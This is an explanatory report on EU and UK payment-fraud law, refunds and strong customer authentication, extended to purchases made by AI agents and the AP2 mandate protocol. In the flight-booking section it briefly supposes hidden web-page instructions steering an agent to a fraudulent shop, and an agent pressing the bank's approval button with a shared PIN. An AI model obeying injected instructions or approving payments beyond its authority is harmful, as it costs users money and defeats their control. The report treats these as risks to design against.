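A fraudster calls a bank customer and claims to work in the bank's fraud department. He says that a thief has broken into the customer's account and that the €9,000 in it will be safe only if the customer immediately moves it to a new account, which in fact belongs to the fraudster. The customer enters the transfer, and the bank's app shows €9,000 and the account number the fraudster dictated. The customer checks both and approves with a fingerprint, and the phone produces a code linked to that amount and account.

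Dynamic linking works as intended here but doesn't help, because the customer meant to send this amount to this account. The caller lied about the reason for the payment, which the authentication code doesn't cover, so even checking the details carefully would not have exposed the lie.

Tricking a payer into approving a payment is called "manipulation of the payer" in EU fraud statistics and "authorised push payment fraud" in Britain. Some versions involve fake investments or messages from a supposed relative who needs money. Criminals often find their victims on social networks and win their trust before asking for a payment.

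### Most credit transfer fraud now works this way

Manipulation of the payer made up 65% of credit transfer fraud by value in 2023 and 74% in 2024, according to the EBA. Its share by number of payments rose from 55% to 71%.

Total credit transfer fraud grew from about €2.0 billion to €2.5 billion over the same period. Manipulation of payers therefore rose from roughly €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion, which accounts for the whole increase, since all other credit transfer fraud fell slightly, from about €0.7 billion to €0.65 billion.

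Deception is much rarer with cards, where it accounted for about 9% of the value of remote fraud in 2024. The EBA suggests that criminals can test large volumes of card numbers where shops don't apply strong customer authentication (SCA), so they have less need to deceive anyone.

Payers also bear a far larger share of losses from credit transfers than from cards. Users bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion in credit transfer losses that providers recorded in 2024, or almost €1.9 billion. For cards, their share was 38%. The national figures for credit transfers vary widely, although PSD2 applies in every country covered.

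| Country | Share of credit transfer losses borne by users, 2024 | Share borne by the reporting providers |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 59% | 40% |
| Norway | 72% | 24% |
| Portugal | 74% | 23% |
| Ireland | 77% | 22% |
| France | 88% | 11% |
| Germany | 89% | 10% |
| Poland | 98% | 2% |
| Slovakia | 100% | 0% |

The EBA offers several possible reasons, including national differences in liability rules, in how customers can pursue a dispute and in how providers report their losses. A few large cases can also distort the figure for a small country. But the EBA suspects that some countries read the law in ways that leave customers with losses their banks should bear.

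### From a valid code to the payer's loss

A bank that refuses a refund can argue as follows:

1. The bank received a valid code for this amount and payee.
2. The payment was therefore authenticated.
3. An authenticated payment is an authorised payment.
4. The payer bears the loss from an authorised payment.

The second line follows from the first if the bank's systems worked properly. The third is wrong because authorisation requires the customer's consent, and a thief with the customer's phone and PIN can pass authentication without that consent.

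The EBA makes this point in a footnote. Its report still uses the term "authorised transaction", which comes from 2018 reporting guidelines, but the EBA acknowledges in the footnote that an authenticated payment was not necessarily authorised. Elsewhere in the report, it suggests that banks may be treating every payment made with SCA as authorised, which would help explain why users bear so much of the loss.

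If banks refunded every payment that a criminal ordered or altered, but none that a deceived customer ordered, users would bear about 74% of the losses. This assumes that banks recovered stolen money equally well in both cases. On that assumption, for users' share to reach 85%, they must also have borne about two-fifths of the losses from payments they never agreed to. However, recorded losses were about €300 million lower than recorded fraud. If banks recovered all of that money from payments that criminals ordered or altered, payments ordered by deceived customers would make up 84% of the losses, and the discrepancy would almost disappear. The figures are consistent with banks wrongly refusing many refunds, but they don't prove it.

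The PSR, which still needs Parliament's final vote, would make the third line harder to defend. Article 49 of the compromise text from the Council of the EU treats a payment as unauthorised if a third party ordered or changed it without the customer's consent, even if they used the customer's real credentials. Under Article 55, the bank would have to prove that the customer authorised a disputed payment, and, as under PSD2, a record of successful SCA would not necessarily be enough. The bank would have to ask the customer what happened before reaching a conclusion, and it could not treat silence alone as proof against them.

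### Refund first, argue later

A Polish case shows what a customer can recover today when a payment was unauthorised. The customer was selling something on an online platform when a supposed buyer sent her a link to confirm the sale. The link led to a copy of her bank's website, where she entered her login details. The criminal used them to transfer about €700. She told her bank the next day, but it refused a refund because it considered her grossly negligent.

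*Payment services* (2026), a press release of 15 October from the Court of Justice of the EU, summarises the court's ruling that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent. The only exception is when the bank reasonably suspects the customer of fraud, and it must report that suspicion to the national authority. The bank can later reclaim the money from the customer if it proves gross negligence.

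It matters whether the refund comes before or after the dispute over negligence, because whoever lacks the money has to sue. A customer who has lost €700 may well give up because of the legal costs. Under the ruling, the bank must refund the customer first and then decide whether to sue. This could change practice in Belgium, where many banks have refused refunds until they have investigated possible gross negligence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU court says banks must refund phishing victims before proving negligence* (2026).

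The PSR, which would replace PSD2, would partly reverse this and give customers a weaker right. Under Article 56 of the compromise text, a bank with objectively justified reasons to suspect gross negligence could investigate for up to 15 business days before deciding on a refund. The bank would have to give the customer its reasons in writing, but the customer would be without the money in the meantime.

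None of this helps the customer who moved €9,000 to the "safe account". The customer ordered the transfer, and the caller did not use the customer's login. PSD2 requires refunds only for unauthorised payments, so the fourth line of the bank's argument holds for most victims of manipulation today.

The result depends on who made the transfer, which has little to do with how careful the customer was. If the caller had persuaded the customer to read out a password and a code, and had then made the transfer himself, the payment would have been unauthorised and the bank would have had to refund it. Instead, he persuaded the customer to approve the transfer. The Council of the EU acknowledges in a recital that such frauds make it harder to tell authorised payments from unauthorised ones, and that the law can no longer limit refunds to unauthorised payments. It also wants courts to consider the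 circumstances in which the customer consented. This leaves room to argue that consent obtained by a lie doesn't count, but doesn't settle whether it does.

### Would refunds make customers careless?

The usual objection to refunding every victim is that customers who expect their money back will take less care. The same recital warns of this "moral hazard", the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the cost, and calls a general right to a refund disproportionate and very expensive for providers.

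This argument has some merit. A customer who is unsure about an investment offer may take the chance if the bank covers the loss. A dishonest customer could also send money to a friend, report a scam and share the refund. But most victims don't weigh up a risk. The customer with the €9,000 believed the transfer was the careful thing to do, so the prospect of a refund could hardly have influenced the decision.

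Who bears the loss also affects a bank's incentive to prevent scams. Suppose a bank could hire a team for €100,000 a year that would stop 100 scams of €2,155 each, the average size of a fraudulent credit transfer in 2024. The team would prevent €215,500 of losses. If customers would have borne 85% of those losses, the bank would save only about €32,000, less than the team costs. If the bank had to refund every victim, it would save the full €215,500 and gain from hiring the team.

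Under both PSD2 and the compromise text, a customer whose gross negligence leads to an unauthorised payment bears the whole loss. Gross negligence is more than an ordinary mistake. The compromise text describes it as conduct showing a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping login details next to the card in a form that anyone could easily find and read.

Harder cases depend on the circumstances, and the text suggests several that a bank or court should consider:

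- how new and complex the fraud was
- whether the customer had fallen for the same kind of fraud before
- whether the customer had any known characteristics that made them more vulnerable
- whether the bank gave a clear warning specific to the payment
- whether the customer disregarded a direct intervention by the bank

A bank that shows the same general warning before every payment would gain little from the fourth point, and its customers would soon stop reading the warning. A bank whose employee phones to say "we think this is a scam" gives the customer much better information, and has a much stronger case if the customer pays anyway.

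Countries interpret gross negligence very differently, so the text encourages the EBA to issue guidelines. Until it does, customers who make the same mistake in different countries may get different results.

### Checking whose account it is

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name and account number match before a customer authorises a transfer in euros. If the name the customer entered nearly matches the one on the account, the customer sees the account holder's actual name. If it doesn't match, the customer gets a warning within a few seconds but can still make the payment.

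The name check helps when a criminal has altered the account number on a plumber's invoice, which dynamic linking cannot detect. It compares that number with information the criminal doesn't control. When the customer enters the plumber's name, the bank tells them that the account belongs to someone else.

The check is weaker against a criminal who is talking to the victim. The caller with the "safe account" could give the real name of its holder and describe that person as a bank employee. The names would then match, which might even reassure the customer, although a match doesn't show that the account holder is honest. The caller could also predict the warning and explain it away.

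In Portugal, the central bank's service checked the name on 404 million payments in its first year, The Portugal Brief reported. That figure measures how widely banks use the check, but not how many customers cancelled a payment after a warning or how many of those payments were fraudulent. The Council of the EU asserts that such services have substantially reduced fraud and errors where they exist, but cites no figures. The EBA's data end in December 2024, before the check became compulsory across the euro area.

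The PSR would extend the check to all credit transfers, including those in other currencies. If a bank failed to carry out the check properly and the customer paid the wrong account as a result, Article 57 would require the customer's bank to refund the full amount. The customer's bank could then recover its loss from the payee's bank if that bank had caused the mistake. This would give a refund to some customers who authorised the payment, which PSD2's rule on unauthorised payments doesn't do.

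### Spotting a scam payment in time

The PSR would also make both banks check payments for signs of fraud. Manipulation is hard to spot from the payer's side because the right person is using their usual phone in their usual place. The remaining clues, such as an unusually large payment to a new payee, are weaker, and many honest payments share them. For example, a deposit on a house looks much like a transfer to a scammer's "safe account".

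The payee's bank may see more signs of fraud. If an account opened last week receives large sums from strangers and the owner empties it within minutes, that is suspicious whatever the payers believed, and the bank can notice it before any victim complains.

Both banks have less time when the transfer is instant. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of instant transfers in the countries with complete data rose by 98%, and the number of fraudulent ones rose by 175%. An instant transfer was therefore almost 40% more likely to be fraudulent in 2024 than in 2022. The average fraud became smaller, because the total value of fraud rose by only 59%, which was also less than the 74% rise in the value of payments. Since 9 October 2025, most providers in the euro area have had to let customers send instant payments, so any check that takes an hour now comes too late for many transfers.

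Banks don't hold all the evidence. The compromise text would let banks with objective grounds to suspect a user exchange data with phone companies and with the websites that host fraudulent content. Phone companies would also have to take measures against fake caller numbers. Blocking the call that appeared to come from the bank would have protected the customer with the €9,000 better than any question asked after the caller had won their trust.

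### A four-hour delay

Article 51 of the compromise text would require banks to let customers set a maximum amount for each payment or for a period such as a day, and banks could not change that limit on their own. If a customer raised the limit remotely, the increase would take effect after four hours by default.

If the customer has a daily limit of €1,000, the caller can still steal that much. To get the other €8,000 that day, he has to persuade the customer to raise the limit and then keep deceiving them for the four hours before the new limit takes effect. In that time the customer may talk to a relative or phone the bank. Customers could shorten the delay or switch it off, but that change would also take effect only after the current delay, so the caller could not avoid the wait by asking for two changes in a row.

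The delay is a sensible answer to this kind of fraud because it doesn't depend on the customer recognising the scam from the payment details. But it doesn't help customers who never set a limit or set a very high one, and it is less useful against an investment fraud in which the victim sends money willingly for months. It also inconveniences honest customers who need to pay a large sum at short notice.

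A similar four-hour delay would apply when someone remotely activated the bank's app on a new device for an existing customer. The bank would notify the customer through a different channel, giving them time to stop a thief who had obtained their login.

### Refunds when the caller poses as the bank

Article 59 requires a full refund even for some payments that the consumer authorised. It applies if a criminal pretended to be the consumer's own payment provider and used communication channels attributed to that provider, such as its phone number, email address, website or app. The recitals extend the protection to fake copies of the website or app.

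The customer with the €9,000 could use this rule if the call appeared to come from the bank's number. They would have to report the fraud to the police and tell the bank without undue delay after discovering it. The bank would then have 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal. It could refuse only if it had objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer, and it would carry the burden of proof.

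The same customer would have no claim under Article 59 if the caller had pretended to be a police officer, a relative or an investment adviser. The article also protects only consumers, so a small firm could not rely on it.

One reason to draw the line at the bank's own identity is that banks have much more control over misuse of their phone numbers and websites than over a criminal who pretends to be someone's daughter. The text also requires them to take technical precautions against such misuse. But the bank sees the payment in both cases and the customer is equally deceived, so the line reflects the bank's responsibility for its own channels more than the victim's need for protection.

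### When the new rules would apply

The PSR is not yet law. The European Commission proposed it in June 2023, and Parliament and the Council announced a provisional agreement on 27 November 2025 (DLA Piper, *PSD3 and PSR*, 2026). Parliament's economic affairs committee approved that agreement on 5 May 2026 by 50 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026).

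The Council adopted the text as its first-reading position on 29 October. The Portugal Brief gives the date as 5 November, but Berryman cites the Council's voting results for 29 October. Parliament's final vote is due on 14 December. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, and the extended name check after 27 months. If it entered into force in January 2027, victims could use the new refund right from October 2028, and the extended name check would start in April 2029.

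### The British alternative

The UK bases refunds on whether a criminal deceived the customer, regardless of who the criminal pretended to be. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse consumers, very small businesses and small charities for authorised push payment fraud. The rule covers transfers between UK accounts through Faster Payments and CHAPS, the country's two main bank transfer systems, but not card payments or transfers abroad.

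When the rule took effect, the maximum was £85,000 per claim, and a firm could deduct up to £100. The payer's firm refunds the customer and recovers half from the firm that received the money. For a loss of £100,000, without the deduction, each firm would pay £42,500 and the customer would lose £15,000. A firm can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning, but not if a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves.

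| How the criminal got the payer to authorise a transfer | Refund right under PSD2 | Refund right under the PSR, if adopted | UK rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posed as the payer's bank, using its phone number | None | Full amount, for consumers | Up to the maximum |
| Posed as a police officer or relative | None | None under Article 59 | Up to the maximum |
| Offered a fake investment | None | None under Article 59 | Up to the maximum |

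Under the PSR, a consumer who lost €200,000 to a caller posing as their bank could recover all of it, whereas the British maximum would leave them to bear a large part of the loss. The British rule is far more generous for the other frauds in the table.

The two systems also give banks different incentives. Under Article 59, the payer's bank pays the whole refund, and the article gives it no claim against the bank that received the money. The British system splits the refund between the sending and receiving firms, so a firm that let a criminal open an account has a financial reason to close it quickly. The receiving firm is often better placed to notice such an account, so the British arrangement seems better designed on this point.

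Britain's refund rule also makes it possible to test the argument that refunds make customers less careful. If they do, successful scams should have risen there after October 2024, compared with similar countries that didn't introduce refunds. A fall would be harder to interpret, because the rule also gives banks a reason to stop more scams, which could hide an increase in carelessness. The best evidence would come from comparing how customers respond to the same specific warning before and after they gain the right to a refund.

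## Applying the European rule when an AI agent makes the purchase

A traveller tells an AI agent, "Rebook my flight for under €500." The agent compares fares at several airlines and travel sites and picks a seat for €462. To pay for it in the EU, the traveller and the bank must satisfy PSD2 and its technical standards, which lawmakers wrote before such agents existed. The PSR, which still needs Parliament's final vote, would settle some points PSD2 leaves open. The PSR article numbers below come from the April compromise text published by the Council of the EU, and some differ in the version the Council adopted in October.

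### Who initiates the payment

The traveller is the payer because they hold the account. The agent can't be the payer, since both laws define a payer as a natural or legal person. Both also allow for a payment to be started on the payer's behalf, which fairly describes what the agent does when it submits the order.

PSD2 requires SCA when "the payer" initiates an electronic payment, and the PSR text requires it when the payer places a payment order. Article 85 of the PSR text lists kinds of payment that need no SCA, such as telephone orders, and the list does not include orders that software places for the payer. An agent's developer might argue that nobody needs to authenticate because the software placed the order, but anyone could then avoid the rule by using a script.

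The bank must therefore check the traveller's own knowledge, possession or inherence. Some travellers will be tempted to give the agent their PIN and access to their text messages so that it can complete the purchase alone. The bank's computer might well accept the credentials the agent enters, but a PIN that the agent also holds is no longer something only the user knows. PSD2 obliges customers to take reasonable steps to keep such credentials safe. The Council of the EU lists those steps among the circumstances to consider when judging gross negligence, so a traveller whose PIN leaked from the agent's operator would have a weaker claim to a refund.

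The operator could instead check the traveller's fingerprint in its own app. Under Article 87 of the PSR text, the bank would then need an outsourcing agreement with the operator. Under a recital on digital wallets that verify SCA in this way, the bank should remain fully liable for any failure to apply SCA and should have the right to audit the wallet's operator. If the same terms applied to agents, a bank would want to know a good deal about an operator before signing an agreement with it.

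The operator may also need a licence. If its software orders payments from accounts held at other providers, it offers a payment initiation service and would be banned from changing the amount or the payee. That ban restricts very little until the agent has picked a flight, because the traveller's request doesn't specify either one. An agent that only types card details into an airline's website is harder to classify.

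### When the amount and the payee become fixed

When the traveller makes the request, they have set a maximum price but have not chosen a payee. The request therefore can't serve as a dynamically linked approval, however carefully the bank authenticates the traveller.

The unknown price is the easier problem. If a traveller wants to fly with a particular airline and is waiting for a seat, the airline could use the price ceiling that the EBA allows for online groceries. It would ask the traveller to approve up to €500, then charge the fare when a seat became free. The airline would have to offer this option, because at an ordinary checkout it already knows the fare and the traveller must approve that exact amount.

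The technical standards contain no such allowance for an unknown payee. A traveller could approve up to €500 at each of three airlines, but the agent would then have three valid approvals worth up to €1,500 in total. The traveller would have to trust it to use only one. If the agent can buy from any seller it finds, the traveller cannot give a dynamically linked approval until the agent has chosen a seller.

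### Approving once the agent has found the flight

The simplest lawful method is for the agent to fill in the booking and stop at the payment page. The bank's app shows €462 and the merchant's name, the traveller approves with a fingerprint, and the resulting authentication code is valid only for that payment. If the fare rises to €489 before the traveller looks at the phone, the bank needs a new approval, even though that is within the limit the traveller gave the agent.

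This protects the traveller against some failures of the agent as well as against thieves. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions that lead the agent to a fraudulent ticket shop. The agent's summary might name a well-known airline, but the bank's app would show the shop's name. Like the plumber's customer who approves on a second device, the traveller needs to read the screen.

That protection depends on the agent being unable to approve the purchase itself. An agent that can operate the traveller's phone could open the bank's app and press the approval button. It can't supply a fingerprint, but it could enter a PIN that the traveller had shared with it. For the bank's check to work, developers should therefore not let the agent control the device or the credentials that the traveller uses to approve purchases.

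The authentication code doesn't cover the date, the route, the passenger's name, the baggage allowance or the refund terms, so an agent that books the wrong day still gets a valid code. The agent makes its most important choices before it places the order, so the traveller has to check them somewhere else, preferably on the airline's own booking page. If a travel site sells the ticket, the bank's app may not name the airline.

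The traveller must also be available to approve the purchase when the fare appears. Someone who wants an agent to watch prices overnight and buy the first good seat won't want to be woken to give a fingerprint, but the seat may be gone if they wait until morning.

### Paying without an approval at the time

Under current law, some payments can go through without SCA at the time of purchase. The table compares these payments with those approved at the checkout.

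| Route | What the traveller sees before the money moves | What the payment rules fix | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval at checkout | €462 and the merchant's name | Amount and payee | Date, route and ticket terms |
| Low-risk exemption | Possibly nothing | A maximum that depends on the provider's fraud rate | Payee, exact amount and flight |
| Trusted payee | The payee's name, when adding it to the list | Payee | Amount and flight |
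| Secure corporate process | Whatever the company chooses to show | Security equivalent to PSD2's, as judged by the regulator | Amount, payee and flight, unless the process limits them |
| Standing mandate to the airline | The terms of the mandate, when granting it | Payee | Amount and flight, unless the mandate limits them |

The low-risk exemption will seldom apply to a €462 card payment, because few providers are likely to have a card fraud rate low enough for the €500 tier. An agent that shops from a data centre, through a browser the bank has never seen, could also easily look like a thief using a stolen card number.

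The agent can't choose an exemption, because the payer's provider always makes the final decision. An agent tested only on exempt purchases might fail when a bank unexpectedly asks for SCA. It would need a way to pause, contact the traveller and resume the booking without paying twice.

If the airline is on the traveller's list of trusted payees, the bank may skip SCA whatever the ticket costs. The €500 limit is then only in the agent's instructions, which the bank doesn't see. A payment made this way can go only to the trusted airline and not to the fraudulent ticket shop, but the same hidden instructions could still lead the agent to buy a ticket in a stranger's name. The list works better for a landlord or a relative than for a business that sells things a thief can use.

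A company has more freedom than a consumer because it can connect an agent to a secure corporate payment process. The company might give the agent a single-use card number that works only with airlines and only up to €500, and ask a manager to approve anything more expensive. The company would set these controls itself. The regulator assesses the security of the payment process, which doesn't ensure that the agent will choose a sensible flight.

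The traveller can also give the airline a standing mandate, for example to move them to the next available flight after a cancellation and charge any difference in fare. The traveller should set a maximum charge in the mandate because the payment rules don't impose one. If the maximum were €500 and the airline charged €480, the charge would be very unlikely to qualify for a refund as unexpectedly high, even if the new flight left on the wrong day. The traveller would have to dispute the wrong day with the airline as a problem with the ticket.

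### Why a requested purchase is not merchant-initiated

Merchant-initiated transactions (MITs) are attractive to anyone selling an agent because they avoid SCA at the time of payment, with no limit on the amount. Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, argues that the agent's purchase of the €462 ticket could not count as one under the PSR, because the customer who says "buy me this" has triggered the payment.

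Article 3(56) of the PSR text supports this conclusion. It sets several conditions, and the traveller's request meets few of them:

- The payer must have given a mandate that authorises the payee to place the payment order. The traveller authorised the agent, and the airline knew nothing of it.
- The mandate must rest on an agreement between the payer and the payee for products or services. When the traveller sent the request, the agent hadn't yet chosen an airline, so no such agreement with the seller need have existed.
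- The payment must not need a specific action by the payer to trigger it. Here the traveller sent a message asking for the purchase.

Article 85(2) rules out "any interaction or involvement of the payer", and someone who asked for the flight and set the price limit was plainly involved. A developer would therefore have difficulty answering the last point by arguing that the message triggered only the agent, which then dealt with the airline.

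The objection about the mandate applies less generally than the objection about the trigger, because Berryman says only that users *typically* give the mandate to the agent instead of the merchant. If the agent's operator sold the ticket itself, as a travel agency can, the operator would be the payee and the traveller could give it a mandate directly. A one-off request would still not meet the definition, because the traveller would have triggered the charge. But if the traveller had told the operator months earlier, "Whenever my flight is cancelled, put me on the next one for under €500," the cancellation would trigger the charge and the arrangement could meet the definition.

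A traveller who asks for one flight today must approve that payment, while a traveller who authorises an open-ended series of flights may need SCA only when setting up the mandate. Oddly, the second traveller takes the greater risk but gets less protection from dynamic linking. Lawmakers accepted this for electricity bills and subscriptions, where the customer knows the seller and has a fair idea of the price, but an agent's purchases could vary far more in both seller and price.

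The one-off request would also fail under Article 85a, the parallel arrangement for bank transfers, because the traveller and the airline have no earlier agreement on frequency and amounts. According to a recital, this arrangement should be available as soon as the PSR enters into force, so standing instructions to a known seller could become easier well before most of the regulation applies.

None of these definitions is law yet. PSD2 doesn't define a merchant-initiated transaction, as Berryman notes, so whether SCA applies today depends on who initiates the payment. The EBA considers that the payer initiates an ordinary online card purchase. It would be strange if having software fill in the form changed that, so the traveller's purchase probably needs SCA or an exemption under current law too.

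A merchant could still label the payment wrongly. The 3-D Secure protocol lets a merchant request authentication without the cardholder present, and the request can carry a code meaning "other payment". Berryman points out that this code records only what the sender says the payment is and doesn't decide its legal status. He ends the post by asking banks whether they already receive agent purchases marked as merchant-initiated. The question is sensible because the EBA suspects that providers misclassify some card payments. Banks could answer it by comparing a sample of payments marked this way with what the customers say they asked for.

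### Whether a contract can supply the consent

Another argument for letting the agent pay alone is that Article 64 of PSD2 allows a payer to consent to a *series* of payments, in whatever form the payer and the bank have agreed. A bank could therefore write into its contract that an order from the customer's registered agent counts as the customer's consent if it is for no more than €500 and pays an airline. The traveller would then have authorised the €462 payment before anyone knew the airline or the fare.

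This is a good argument about consent, but it doesn't remove the need for SCA. The customer and the bank can arrange consent between themselves, but Article 97 requires the bank to apply SCA and does not let a consumer waive it by contract. The bank in this example would still have to authenticate the traveller for the specific payment, find an exemption or refuse the order. Its contract would be most useful for exempt payments, as evidence that the customer agreed to them.

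Such a contract also has a disadvantage for the customer. If the agent books a €462 flight on the wrong day, the payment falls within the agreed terms, and the bank can say that the traveller authorised it. Without the contract, the traveller could argue that they never consented to that particular flight. If the agent pays €640, the traveller has the better case, because the payment exceeded the agreed limit. A bank that offers this service should enforce the limit itself instead of relying on the agent to stay within it.

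Under a recital in the PSR text, contract terms that would increase the consumer's burden of proof are void, so a clause presuming that every order from the agent was correct would be risky for the bank. The text does not specify whether an agent that makes a mistake counts as a third party acting without consent or as a tool whose errors are the customer's responsibility. This distinction matters a great deal for refunds, and a valid authentication code wouldn't resolve it.

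The law firm Pinsent Masons expects new UK rules on consent and authorisation for transactions by agents. Its view is relevant to the EU too, because the UK's present SCA rules derive from PSD2. The traveller's case suggests that new rules would make a difference when a consumer sets the terms of a purchase in advance. The existing rules work for a purchase that the traveller approves at the checkout, but they provide no way for a consumer to give a bank an enforceable instruction to pay any airline up to €500, once, before Friday.

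### What regulators have said about agents

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has taken more public steps than other regulators toward rules for payments by AI agents. One of its payments priorities for 2026 was to consider with the Treasury whether rules need to change to support these payments, according to Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*. In October it announced a plan for a framework covering an agent's identity, the authority delegated to it, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The FCA's chief data officer included the plan in a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026).

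The traveller's case has gaps in each of these areas. A reliable way to identify an agent would help a bank distinguish it from a thief using unfamiliar software. A common form of delegated authority could let the bank see the €500 limit, which it now has no way of knowing. Rules on accountability could determine who pays when the agent books the wrong day.

In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA is most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and begin to move money, borrow or invest at speed and scale. Firms must work out which of these activities need authorisation, and a product that doesn't need it at launch may need it later as its functions grow, for example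 from comparing fares to paying for them. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA also wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers, and that it published examples of good and poor practice.

In November 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA) found no significant contradictions between the EU's AI Act and the laws on banking and payments, and no immediate need for new or revised guidelines, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector*. The EBA's factsheet was about the AI Act, so it does not establish that the SCA rules suit agents.

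The EBA could address agents directly if Parliament adopts the PSR. Article 89 would give it one year from the regulation's entry into force to submit new draft technical standards, including the exemptions from SCA. The EBA would have to allow for innovative means of payment while keeping customers' money safe. An exemption for agents would have to fit the criteria in Article 85(11), which include the level of fraud risk, so agent developers would benefit from starting to collect fraud figures for agent purchases now.

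## Signing instructions for an agent before the purchase is known

Several payment firms are building ways for a customer to sign limits in advance and let an AI agent choose the purchase. The best documented is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. More than 60 firms supported it at launch, including Mastercard, PayPal and Revolut, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, is to continue the work.

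AP2 defines signed messages that the agent, the merchant and the payment firms exchange so that each can check what the customer agreed to. The money itself moves through an ordinary payment.

### Two mandates, open or closed

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* splits the customer's approval into two signed documents. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy certain goods, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment firms that it may pay for them. A mandate is *closed* if it covers one finished order and *open* if it sets limits on an order the agent has not yet found.

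| | Checkout Mandate | Payment Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Required in the closed form | The order as signed by the merchant, and a hash of it | The same hash, the payee, the amount and currency, and the card or other payment method |
| Limits available in the open form | Merchants; product identifiers and quantities | Payees, amount, payment methods, payment initiation services, total budget, frequency and dates; a link to the open Checkout Mandate |
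| Who must check it | Merchant | Credential provider, card network if involved, and the merchant's payment processor |

The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the customer's card details. Because both closed mandates contain a hash of the same order, a thief can't attach a stolen Payment Mandate to a different order. Either mandate can carry an expiry time. An open mandate must contain the agent's public key, so that no other software can use it.

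The customer approves the mandates on what AP2 calls a *trusted surface*. This could be a bank's app, a browser or an ordinary part of the shopping app, but it must not rely on a language model. The trusted surface then signs the mandates with a key that belongs to the customer or to the company that provides the agent. The company's key is simpler to set up, but the merchant and the payment firms then have only the company's word that the customer agreed, and the company may have a stake in any later dispute.

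### A purchase with the shopper present

Suppose a shopper asks an agent for running shoes under €120 and stays to approve the purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a sequence like this:

1. The agent puts a €109 pair in a cart, and the merchant signs the finished order.
2. The agent asks the credential provider which cards the shopper has and selects one.
3. The agent drafts both closed mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
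4. The trusted surface displays the order and the payment. The shopper approves with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token, a substitute for the card number.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which checks that the hash matches its latest version of the order.
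7. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token and the Payment Mandate belong to this order.
8. Once the payment has gone through, the merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

This sequence does not require the bank that issued the card to check anything. The bank may receive the Payment Mandate and a signal that an agent was involved, and it can ask for a further check through 3-D Secure. But under PSD2, the payer's own provider must verify the authentication code. A European bank that relied on the AP2 checks alone would leave that verification to other firms.

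### A purchase with the shopper absent

Fewer consumers would let agents authorise payments (37%) than would let them search for and compare products (56%), according to a survey reported in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

Suppose the two models the shopper likes both cost more than €120, and the agent is to wait for a price cut.

1. The agent repeats the task back to the shopper and drafts two open mandates. They allow one pair of either model in size 42, from either of two shops, for less than €120, within a week.
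2. The shopper approves these limits on the trusted surface, which signs the open mandates. The shopper can now leave.
3. Three days later, one shop cuts its price to €112. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the order.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this order and signs them with its own key. Each contains a hash of the open mandate on which it relies.
5. The credential provider receives the open and closed Payment Mandates. It checks both signatures, confirms that the agent's key is the one named in the open mandate, and tests the payee and the amount against the limits. It then issues a token.
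6. The merchant checks the two Checkout Mandates in the same way, testing the shoes and its own identity against the limits. The payment then proceeds as before.

A merchant or credential provider must not ignore a limit it can't evaluate. It returns an error, and the agent can then ask the shopper to approve the finished order directly. In the EU, the payment would also need strong customer authentication or an exemption, like the flight in the previous section.

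### One payment or a range of payments

The two versions of the purchase compare very differently with the four requirements of dynamic linking.

| Requirement | Shopper present | Shopper absent |
|---|---|---|
| The payer knows the amount and payee | Yes, from the trusted surface | Only the limits |
| The approval is specific to them | Yes, and to the goods | The shopper's signature covers the limits; the agent's covers the payment |
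| Someone verifies the match | Merchant, credential provider and processor | The same parties, which also check the limits |
| Any change is fatal | Yes | Only once the agent has signed, and it can still sign a different order within the limits |

When the shopper is present, AP2 goes further than European law because the signature also covers the goods. If the merchant changed the colour of the shoes after the approval, the hash would no longer match.

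When the shopper is absent, the closed mandate still protects the finished order from merchants and thieves, but the shopper never approved that order. The AP2 glossary describes dynamic linking as ensuring that the payer explicitly consents to details such as the amount and the payee. A shopper who signed "either shop, under €120" has not consented to a specific amount or payee.

A dynamically linked code is valid for one payee and one amount. The open mandate, with two permitted shops and any whole-cent amount from €0.01 to €119.99, allows 2 × 11,999 = 23,998 combinations. The shopper can reduce that number by naming one shop and a narrower price range. If the mandate named one payee and set equal minimum and maximum amounts, it would specify the payment as exactly as a dynamically linked code, but the agent could no longer benefit from an unexpected price cut.

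### What can go wrong within "shoes under €120"

AP2 has no standard limit for a category such as shoes. Its item limit is a list of product identifiers, and the identifier in one example specifies the model, colour and size. The agent must therefore turn "running shoes" into a list of products before the shopper signs, or leave the goods unrestricted. A firm may define a new kind of limit for categories, but any verifier that doesn't recognise it must treat the purchase as failing the test.

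The table shows which of the agent's mistakes would still get through if a merchant and a credential provider supported a category limit, and how much additional limits would help.

| What the agent does | Category and ceiling only | Named shops added | Exact products added as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys from a fraudulent shop | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Buys high heels, or the wrong size | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
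| Pays €119 for a pair that another permitted shop sells for €80 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
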